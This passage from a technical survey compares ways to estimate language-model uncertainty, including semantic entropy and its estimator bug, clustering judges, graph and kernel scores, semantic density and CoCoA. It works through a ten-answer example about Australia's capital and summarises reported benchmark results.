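The formula has one term for each cluster, so each meaning appears once, however often the model expressed it. Kuhn and colleagues describe the formula as unbiased, meaning right on average. That would be true if each term came from an independent draw of a meaning, so that the likely meaning appeared in about 90% of the terms. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) identified this error in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, after inspecting the 2023 code.

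The error can reverse the ranking of questions:

| Cluster probabilities | True entropy | 2023 estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

With two clusters, an even split gets the lowest score, although it is the most uncertain case. The 2023 estimator probably worked as well as it did because very unlikely meanings seldom appear in the samples. A meaning with probability 0.01 appears in only about one in ten sets of ten samples, and without it the score is close to zero. Extra clusters usually indicate more uncertainty, and the formula gives them a higher score.

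Aichberger and colleagues compared the 2023 estimator with a corrected one that weights each cluster's logarithm by its probability. The correction raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of four OPT models and three question sets. The gains were small on TriviaQA and CoQA (0.014 to 0.027). On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the original scored 0.405 to 0.512, roughly chance or worse, while the corrected version scored 0.781 to 0.896. TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences, so the raw cluster totals probably depend heavily on length and wording.

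The formula in the 2024 paper avoids the error. Farquhar and colleagues divide each cluster's total by the sum of all the totals, so that the shares $P(C_i \mid x)$ add up to one, and then apply the entropy formula:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x).$$

For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives the correct entropy of 0.33. The division is needed partly because the method uses length-normalised sequence probabilities, which can add up to more than one within a single cluster.

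Discrete semantic entropy doesn't need token probabilities. It sets each cluster's probability to its share of the sampled answers:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of answers in } C_i}{\text{number of sampled answers}}.$$

Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted version.

### Ten answers, worked through

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

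| Answer | Times drawn | Sequence probability | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.25 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.12 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 1 | 0.05 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.10 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.05 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.03 | Melbourne |

There are three clusters, with six, three and one answers. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

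If the software counted each exact string separately, the entropy would be 1.70. The vote share is 0.6.

The probabilities of the sampled strings add up to 0.42 for Canberra, 0.15 for Sydney and 0.03 for Melbourne. The total is 0.60, and the other 0.40 belongs to strings that did not appear. Without length normalisation, the estimators give these results:

| Estimator | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
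| 2023 formula | Average of 0.87, 1.90 and 3.51 | 2.09 |
| 2024 formula | Entropy of shares 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Discrete | Entropy of shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first score is nearly three times the second for the same ten answers, so a threshold chosen for one estimator does not work for another.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses another version, which averages the negative logarithms over sampled answers, so a cluster that appears six times counts six times. This removes the main error of the 2023 formula. But the method doesn't rescale the cluster totals to add up to one, and the missing 0.40 raises the score to 1.44. If a model's answers vary a lot in wording, a small sample misses more of the probability and the score rises, which brings back some of the sensitivity to phrasing that clustering was meant to remove.

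The calculation above counts each distinct string once. Code that instead adds a string's probability every time the string is drawn weights common answers twice, by their probability and by their frequency. In this example, that error changes the shares to 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02 and lowers the entropy from 0.75 to 0.59. With many samples, it has the same effect as squaring each string's probability before rescaling, so the model looks more certain than it is.

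Farquhar and colleagues note that the discrete and weighted versions converge as the number of samples grows. This holds for plain sequence probabilities, but length normalisation changes the weights permanently, so the two versions may settle on different values. The discrete version is easier to interpret because it estimates how often the model expresses each meaning at the chosen sampling settings. Its drawback is coarseness: ten answers can split into clusters of different sizes in only 42 ways, so many questions get exactly the same score. The smallest possible disagreement, nine answers against one, moves the score from 0 to 0.33. (Small samples also bias the estimate, because they miss rare meanings.)

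The vote share is even coarser. Ten answers split 6-4, 6-3-1 or 6-1-1-1-1 all give a vote share of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67, 0.90 and 1.23. One minus the vote share is a sample estimate of the zero-one measure applied to meanings, which a single greedy answer could not provide. The choice between entropy and the vote share therefore depends on whether the spread among the losing answers is useful information or noise, as did the choice between entropy and the probability of the most likely string.

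### How the judge's errors change the score

All of these estimators take the clusters as given. Liang and colleagues say that an observation of meaning is only as faithful as the relation that defines it, and their example is a judge that has to recognise "10 cents" and "$0.10" as the same answer. The judge can wrongly split one meaning into several clusters, which raises the entropy, or wrongly merge different meanings, which lowers it. A single mistake matters when there are only ten answers:

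| Error on the Australian example | Cluster sizes | Discrete entropy | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Splits off one Canberra answer | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| Merges Sydney and Melbourne | 6, 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Merges Canberra and Sydney | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The last error is the most dangerous because a user would see strong agreement even though the model named a wrong city four times in ten.

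Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge, a DeBERTa model trained on a general collection of entailment examples, against their own labels for 300 generations from each question set. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. (Their appendix gives the second figure as 95.3%.)

Those rates are high for single decisions, but errors add up over a whole cluster. If ten answers all mean the same thing and each of the nine comparisons independently has a 92.7% chance of being right, the chance of at least one false split is 49%. Real errors aren't independent, since a judge that fails on one unusual phrasing will probably fail whenever that phrasing appears, so errors are concentrated in some questions. Even so, a small nonzero entropy is weak evidence that the answers disagree.

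The judge's accuracy also depends on the text it receives. At a temperature of 1.5, OPT often produced meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and the same judge was right in only 61% of the 100 decisions that Kuhn and colleagues inspected. There may be no correct answer to whether two meaningless answers are equivalent.

More samples do not always make up for a poor judge. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied questions with three possible meanings and a judge whose error rate depends on which two meanings it is comparing. Such a judge might confuse Sydney with Melbourne more often than with Canberra. They assumed that the researcher knows all the error rates exactly, and that the information in each verdict shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ as the number of answers $n$ grows. When every pair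 of different meanings has the same error rate and the judge is equally good at recognising each meaning, the entropy can still be estimated for $\beta$ up to 3/4. For the pair-dependent judges they analysed, the limit falls to 2/3 or 5/8, and beyond it no method converges on the right value. These results are for very weak judges and very large samples, so little can be concluded from them about ten answers and a judge that is 93% accurate. They do suggest that average accuracy does not fully describe a judge, because it also matters which meanings the judge confuses.

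### NLI models, language models and embeddings

An NLI model takes little compute and needs no prompt, but it is trained on ordinary sentences written by people, while sampled answers may be single words or rambling explanations. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured the effect on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. When they paired a very short correct answer with a much longer one with the same meaning, the average NLI similarity was 0.29. When they paired a full sentence with the bare reference answer, it was 0.27. These low scores suggest false splits, where answers with the same meaning are put in different groups.

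The main alternative to DeBERTa is to prompt a general language model. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first semantically entailed the second. The model could reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They chose GPT-3.5 over DeBERTa for sentence-length answers because its decisions agreed well with human raters' and led to good error detection.

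For claims in biographies they went back to DeBERTa, which worked better there but missed more genuine matches. They therefore loosened the rule to match two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This helps when one answer only adds detail, but the looser rule is by design not transitive. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", so both dates can join a cluster whose first answer is "1998", even though they contradict each other.

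Refusals can also make semantic entropy misleading. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language-model judges clustered short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The judges' most common mistake was putting long-winded refusals that all meant "I don't know" in separate clusters. Even when grouped correctly, ten refusals in one cluster have an entropy of zero, the same as ten confident answers that agree. For GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown".

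Embeddings are a third option. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. Software can then group answers whose vectors are close together. The number of model runs grows more slowly than with NLI. Ten answers need ten runs of the embedding model and some quick arithmetic, while comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of an NLI model.

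General-purpose embeddings are poorly suited to grouping answers by meaning because they measure similarity of topic. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the altered answers contradicted the originals but had an average similarity to them of 0.91. A vector from inside the language model itself did little better, with an average similarity of 0.87 between contradictory sentences that had the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Embeddings therefore tend to group answers that have different meanings, whereas NLI models tend to separate answers that mean the same thing.

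No clustering method agreed best with human annotators on every measure. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measured how often each method agreed with the annotators on whether two answers belonged in the same cluster. In two test conditions, an NLI judge agreed on 85% and 89% of pairs, a language model on 84% and 80%, and an embedding method on 82% and 79%. The language model came first in both conditions when the methods were scored by the mutual information between their clusters and the human ones. The ranking depends on whether the measure gives more weight to the many easy pairs or to the overall structure of the clusters.

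Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers should train a judge specifically to group answers by meaning. They sampled answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had a larger model mark them right or wrong. They then trained an encoder, which receives the question with each answer, to place two correct answers to a question close together and an incorrect answer further away. The training data contains no pairs of matching wrong answers, but they report that the encoder also groups identical errors, as semantic entropy requires.

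Replacing the NLI judge with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and question sets, some of which included images. It also cut the time for comparing 20 answers from 1.18 seconds to 0.03. The size of the AUROC gain calls for some caution because the NLI baseline was unusually weak. It scored 0.577 on TriviaQA, whereas Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 with an NLI judge and different models. Part of the gain may come from replacing a judge that was poorly suited to these answers. Still, the entropy formula was unchanged, so the gap shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

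Computer code is an extreme example, because two programs can look alike and behave differently, and an NLI model is not trained to tell them apart. When *Functional Entropy* (2026) used an NLI judge to cluster sampled programs, the number of clusters barely varied between problems, so semantic entropy detected errors at close to chance level. Grouping the programs by functional equivalence instead gave a much wider range of cluster counts and better error detection.

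### Embedding Semantic Entropy

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the NLI judge with a standard clustering algorithm. The software joins the question to each of ten answers, converts the results into vectors, and clusters them with K-medoids, trying several numbers of clusters. K-medoids represents each cluster by one of its members, so a person can easily inspect a cluster by reading its representative answer.

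Three rules determine the number of clusters. The first rejects any grouping in which a cluster's members are on average too far from their representative. The second uses the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them; lower values are better. The third stops adding clusters when the index no longer improves much. The final score is a probability-weighted entropy, so the method still requires token probabilities.

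They tested it on five question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations and beat ordinary semantic entropy in 16. But the average gain over semantic entropy was only 0.005, the largest was 0.023, and no difference exceeded the reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. On elementary maths problems, it did worse than semantic entropy for three of the four models.

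The comparison also gave the new method an advantage, because Raveendran and colleagues tuned two of its thresholds separately for each model and question set, choosing the values with the highest cross-validated AUROC. That tuning uses correctness labels, which ordinary semantic entropy doesn't need, and it could easily account for an average gain of 0.005. The results support the modest conclusion that embeddings can match an NLI judge on short factual answers if labelled data is available for setting the thresholds.

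Another weakness of the algorithm as described is that it considers only groupings with two or more clusters, unless all the vectors are practically identical. If a model answers "Paris" nine times and "It's Paris" once, the algorithm would split the answers into at least two clusters, and the entropy would be above zero even though they all mean the same thing. These tests would mostly miss the problem because the model was prompted for the briefest possible answer, which would make most matching answers identical. The problem would be more serious for full sentences, where separating meaning from wording is most useful.

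### How much detail counts as a difference

A more accurate judge can't settle every clustering decision, because the right grouping sometimes depends on why the question is being asked. Farquhar and colleagues give the example "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" The model answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The judge put these answers in separate clusters, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Predictive entropy, which ignores meaning, correctly didn't flag it.

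The judge was right to separate the dates under the strict definition, bidirectional entailment, because the full date implies the year but the year does not imply the full date. The difference probably didn't matter to the person asking, though. In another example from Farquhar and colleagues, the sampled answers placed refineries and power plants in either the "industrial" or the "heavy industrial" sector of construction. One answer is again more specific than the other, but they treat both as one meaning. The judge separated the dates but merged the sectors, whereas a strict rule would separate both pairs and a lenient one would merge both.

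Grouping answers more finely can only raise the entropy or leave it unchanged. Suppose five answers give 1 October 1998 and five give 3 May 1998. If someone wants only the year, all ten agree and the entropy is 0, but if they are checking a contract date, the answers split evenly and the entropy is 0.69. The first value is computed over years and the second over full dates, so neither is the model's one true uncertainty.

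Giving the judge the question helps. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without it, the AUROC of one of their scores fell in all 18 combinations, from an average of 0.759 to 0.742. But the question doesn't always make clear how much detail the user needs, as the BSkyB example shows. It seems sensible to state the required precision in the judge's instructions, and to merge two answers when the difference would not change what the user does next. In an experiment, the equivalence judge and the correctness judge should use the same precision. Otherwise the correctness judge may accept "1998" even though that answer raises the uncertainty score.

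Even with a clear standard, some answers have no obvious cluster. If the contract checker's ten answers also included "1998", that answer would be consistent with both dates but wouldn't mean the same as either. Giving it its own cluster counts a vague answer as a different one, while adding it to another cluster assumes detail it doesn't contain. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that assigning each answer to a single cluster may be too strict, and propose using degrees of similarity instead.

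## Agreement scores that do not need groups

Other scores compare the answers in pairs and measure how much each pair agrees, instead of assigning each answer to a single cluster. Most need only the text of the answers. Some rate each answer separately, whereas semantic entropy gives one number for the whole question.

### Word overlap, distinct meanings and votes

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers. One measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" share one word out of two, so their similarity is 0.5. A common alternative, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

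Word overlap measures similarity in meaning only crudely. "The capital is Canberra" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to "The capital is Sydney" but only 0.25 to "Canberra". For the ten answers about Australia's capital in the previous section, the average similarity between pairs is 0.24, although 40% of the pairs name the same city. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) add in *Generating with Confidence* that Jaccard similarity ignores word order and can miss a negation.

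Another simple score is the number of distinct meanings, which is three in the Australian example. It still relies on the clustering algorithm to form the clusters, but does not take their sizes into account. Splits of 8-1-1 and 4-3-3 both score three, although their entropies are 0.64 and 1.09.

Vote share comes from self-consistency, a way of choosing an answer that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced to make models more accurate. A few worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The software samples many such outputs, extracts the final answer from each and discards the reasoning. It then returns the most common answer:

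$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the sum counts how many of the $m$ outputs end in answer $a$.

One test question describes a 60-mile bike trip with stops 20 miles from the start and 15 miles from the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled output subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Voting among sampled answers works if different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

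With 40 outputs per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of LaMDA, a smaller Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting PaLM's votes by sequence probability. With length normalisation, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because the outputs had similar normalised probabilities. Without normalisation, accuracy fell to 59.9%.

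In the same paper, Wang and colleagues suggested using the vote share, the fraction of outputs that agree with the majority answer, as a confidence score. If 26 of 40 outputs give the answer 25 miles, for example, the vote share is 0.65. On GSM8K, the vote share correlated strongly with accuracy, so they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. Answers are easy to match when they are numbers or multiple-choice options, but free-form answers require an equivalence judge, as in semantic entropy.

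### Building a graph of the answers

Lin and colleagues wanted a graded alternative to counting meanings. In their example, a model asked "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" might answer "Olympia" or "Greece". These answers are neither the same nor completely different.

The method starts with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers, either the Jaccard similarity or a probability from an NLI model. One answer can entail another without the reverse being true, so the software averages the scores for the two directions. It stores the results in a matrix $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$. The matrix describes a graph in which each answer is a point and each similarity is the strength of a link.

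An answer's degree, $D_{ii}$, is the sum of its similarities to all $m$ answers, including itself. Dividing by $m$ gives a confidence score for that answer, and averaging over the answers gives an uncertainty score for the question:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(i) = \frac{D_{ii}}{m}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{ii}.$$

Suppose the similarity between two answers is 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. The ten Australian answers split 6-3-1, so each Canberra answer has a degree of 6, each Sydney answer 3 and the Melbourne answer 1. The degrees sum to 36 + 9 + 1 = 46, so the degree score is 1 − 46/100, or 0.54. This is the chance that two answers drawn from the ten, with replacement, name different cities. The confidence scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which equal the cities' vote shares, so the degree of a majority answer is a graded form of its vote share.

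The other two measures use the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph hangs together:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. Lin and colleagues therefore define a graded count of meanings:

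$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k).$$

In the Australian example, three eigenvalues are 0 and seven are 1, so the score is 3, the number of clusters. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the score, like the plain count, does not depend on the sizes of the clusters.

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which places similar answers close together. An answer's eccentricity is its distance from the average position. With three eigenvectors, this distance is 0.26 for each Canberra answer, 0.48 for each Sydney answer and 0.95 for the Melbourne answer. The score for the whole question is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.41. In this example, that score also depends only on the number of clusters, but each answer's distance reflects the size of its cluster.

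### What partial similarity changes

The BSkyB question from the previous section shows the benefit of partial similarity. Suppose five answers give "1998" and five give "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the similarity averaged over both directions is 0.5 instead of 0. The table compares this case with two contradictory dates, and with different Australian cities that are given a similarity of 0.2.

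| Ten answers | Similarity between different answers | Degree score | Eigenvalue score | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory dates, 5-5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Year and full date, 5-5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| Cities, 6-3-1 | 0 | 0.54 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Cities, 6-3-1 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.90 |

Unlike semantic entropy, the graph scores distinguish the harmless difference in detail from the contradiction. But in the last row, a little spurious similarity between cities lowers the eigenvalue score by more than a third, putting it below the score for the two contradictory dates.

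General-purpose embeddings make this much worse. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers, and at that value the degree score for the Australian example falls to 0.05. This spurious similarity would not change the ranking of questions by degree if it were the same for every question, but it probably varies, because some wrong answers share more wording or topic with the right one than others do.

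The choice between entailment and contradiction also matters. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model's answers about why the plague of Athens was so devastating included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". A score based on the absence of contradiction indicated low uncertainty because these answers don't contradict each other, although most of them were poor. A score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty because the answers don't support each other.

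### How the graph scores performed

Lin and colleagues tested four models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2, OPT and GPT-3.5) on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They sampled 20 answers per question and had GPT-3.5 judge correctness. Its judgments matched human checks about 95% of the time. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is the accuracy on the questions that remain after refusing the most uncertain ones, averaged over all refusal rates. Refusing questions in random order gives the model's ordinary accuracy.

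| Score | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 | Natural Questions, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.2 | 76.2 | 44.1 |
| Number of meanings | 78.8 | 91.4 | 57.6 |
| Lexical similarity | 80.3 | 91.7 | 61.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 | 62.4 |
| Degree | 85.3 | 93.1 | 63.4 |
| Eccentricity | 84.7 | 93.1 | 63.4 |
| Eigenvalue score | 85.0 | 93.1 | 63.6 |
| Perfect order | 87.0 | 96.5 | 77.6 |

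Lin and colleagues found that the three graph scores performed about equally well, and that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of score. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, answering only the half of questions with the lowest degree scores would raise accuracy from 62% to about 90%. Semantic entropy, however, did best on TriviaQA with LLaMA 2.

Lexical similarity beat the number of meanings in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though it captures meaning only crudely. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA, lexical similarity scored 86.6, while the number of meanings scored 80.7, only slightly above the 79.8 for a random order. A plausible reason is that the number of meanings ignores how many answers share each meaning, while lexical similarity averages overlap across pairs of answers and so reflects how many pairs agree.

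### Kernel language entropy

Kernel language entropy combines graded similarity with an entropy formula. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues motivate it in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) by pointing out that strict clustering separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it does from "house".

The method stores the similarities in a matrix $K$, called a kernel. The kernel must be symmetric, have no negative eigenvalues and have diagonal entries that add up to 1. Its eigenvalues then also add up to 1 and can play the role of probabilities. The score is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

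$$\text{VNE}(K) = -\text{Tr}[K \ln K] = -\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

This equals semantic entropy if all kernel entries between different clusters are zero and every entry within a cluster $C_i$ of $m_i$ answers is $p(C_i \mid x)/m_i$. Each cluster's block of the kernel then has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to the cluster's probability. In the Australian example, if we use the shares of the ten answers as probabilities, every entry within a block is 0.1. The nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90, as before.

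Nikitin and colleagues got their best results with a different kernel, which does not meet this condition. Its graph scores each pair of answers in both directions, giving 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and adds the two scores. The software then computes a heat kernel, $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is here the unnormalised Laplacian $D - W$, and rescales it. The kernel describes how heat would spread from one answer along the links in time $t$. Answers exchange a lot of heat if they are close and none if no path connects them.

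At the default time of 0.3, the formulas give these values:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy, heat kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0.15 |
| Year and full date, 5-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Two contradictory dates, 5-5 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Cities, 6-3-1 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

The heat kernel treats a year and a full date as being in almost complete agreement. Its scores are not comparable with semantic entropy, because even ten identical answers score above zero.

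The experiments tested each of 12 models on five datasets, including biomedical questions and maths problems. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, had up to 70 billion parameters and gave ten full-sentence answers to each question. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the heat kernel averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across the five datasets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For the largest instruction-tuned Falcon model, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75.

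Two results limit the case for the method. A baseline that asks the model whether its own answer is true averaged 0.77 for the Llama model, so it achieved most of the gain over semantic entropy without comparing answers. For models without instruction tuning, the heat kernel was only slightly better than existing methods. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes token probabilities less reliable, which would favour a score that does not use them.

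### How much weight to give rare answers

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, change two parts of this approach. They let each answer belong partly to several groups, and they replace the von Neumann entropy with the Rényi entropy:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln \sum_i \lambda_i^{\alpha}.$$

The order $\alpha$ controls how much rare meanings count. A meaning that appears once has a large effect when $\alpha$ is low, but the most common meaning dominates as $\alpha$ increases. Li and Du report that their estimates are more stable than those of earlier methods when samples are few or similarity judgments are noisy.

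The formula also connects several of the scores above. Applied to the block kernel for the Australian example, with eigenvalues 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives:

| Order | Rényi entropy | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | The number of meanings, since $\ln 3 = 1.10$ |
| 1 (as a limit) | 0.90 | Discrete semantic entropy |
| 2 | 0.78 | The degree score, since $1 - e^{-0.78} = 0.54$ |
| Infinity (as a limit) | 0.51 | The vote share, since $e^{-0.51} = 0.6$ |

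When similarity is all or nothing, these four scores therefore differ only in how much weight they give the smaller clusters. The number of meanings is the most sensitive to one stray answer or one false split by the judge, and the vote share is the least sensitive.

### Scoring one answer instead of the question

A score for the whole question does not measure how strongly the samples support a particular answer. Suppose a system generates the answer it will show separately from the ten samples. In the Australian example, semantic entropy is 0.90 whether that answer is "Canberra" or "Melbourne", though the samples support "Canberra" much more strongly.

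Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, instead measure how much of the model's probability lies near a particular answer $y_*$:

$$SD(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i} p(y_i \mid x)\,k(y_*, y_i)}{\sum_{i} p(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The $y_i$ are different answers to the same question, and $k$ is a similarity from an NLI model: the probability of entailment plus half the probability of neutral. Thus $k$ is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated answers and 0 for contradictory answers. A high density means high confidence.

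Each distinct string enters the sum once, because its probability already reflects how common it is. In the Australian example, the strings for Canberra have a total probability of 0.42 out of 0.60. If probabilities are not length-normalised and answers naming different cities contradict each other, the density is 0.70 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. These values equal the cluster shares in the 2024 semantic entropy formula.

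The half point for unrelated answers can make the density score misleading. If the NLI model labels every comparison with an irrelevant reply as neutral, that reply gets a density of 0.5, well above the 0.25 for Sydney.

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested seven Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models on four question sets (CoQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the science question set SciQ). Semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.738 for the degree score and 0.622 for semantic entropy. The degree score did best in the other two combinations, and they attribute those two results to badly calibrated sequence probabilities.

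The test's design put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. The software generated ten answers with a search for varied, probable strings, and each distinct answer became a separate test case. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it couldn't rank a right answer above a wrong one. The test supports using semantic density to choose between answers, but it is weaker evidence about which questions a model will get wrong. The gap between semantic density and the degree score was much smaller, and that comparison is probably more informative because both methods use graded similarity.

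### Combining probability with disagreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, also focus on the answer the user sees. They object that the probabilities of paraphrases vary too much for their sum to be reliable, and that averaging over all the samples loses sight of the answer in question. Their score multiplies the answer's own uncertainty by its average disagreement with the samples:

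$$u_{\text{CoCoA}} = u_{\text{info}}(y_*) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y_*, y_i)\big).$$

The first factor can be the negative log-likelihood, its length-normalised version or the mean token entropy. The similarity $g$ comes from a model that reads two sentences together and rates how alike they are. The second factor is the answer's expected dissimilarity to another answer sampled from the model, which is its expected loss if that other answer is treated as the truth. *CoCoA* describes multiplying the two factors as a heuristic, but reports that it worked better overall than adding them.

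The answer "Canberra" has a sequence probability of 0.25, which gives a negative log-likelihood of 1.39. Four of the ten samples disagree with it, so with all-or-nothing similarity its score is 1.39 × 0.4, or 0.55. "Sydney" scores 1.61 and "Melbourne" 3.16. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the score is high only if the answer is both improbable and inconsistent with the others. If every sample agrees, the score is 0 even when the wording is improbable, which solves the problem in the earlier Paris example.

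Wording still affects the score when the samples disagree. "The capital is Canberra" has a probability of 0.05, so its score is 1.20, more than twice that of "Canberra", although the two answers mean the same thing.

Vashurin and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The tasks were question answering, translation and summarisation. They used a scale on which 0 is a random order for rejecting answers and 1 is a perfect order, and allowed the software to reject up to half of them. These are the averages for greedy answers on the question-answering tasks, with negative log-likelihood as the first factor:

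| Score | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Degree | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |

Whether adding probability to the disagreement factor helps depends on the task. For Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, disagreement alone scored 0.392 and CoCoA scored 0.485. On TriviaQA, disagreement alone did slightly better, at 0.614 against 0.597. For summaries of news articles, disagreement alone scored 0.024 and CoCoA scored 0.378, so nearly all the useful information came from the probabilities. Two good summaries can emphasise different facts, which may explain why agreement worked so poorly there.

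Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated 46 estimators in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and found that the method offered one of the best combinations of average performance and consistency, though no estimator was reliable in every setting.

### Which answer is the outlier?

Lexical similarity, the number of meanings, the eigenvalue score and kernel language entropy each give one number per question, so they can't identify an outlier among the answers. The other scores can, and the table shows their values for the strings "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with a similarity of 0 between different cities.

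| Score | What it assumes about meaning | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching answers | Two answers either match or don't | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Degree confidence | Answers can match by degrees | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Semantic density | Unrelated answers count as half a match | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Eccentricity | Similar answers lie close together in the graph | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
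| CoCoA | Answers can match by degrees, and wording affects confidence | 0.55 | 1.61 | 3.16 |

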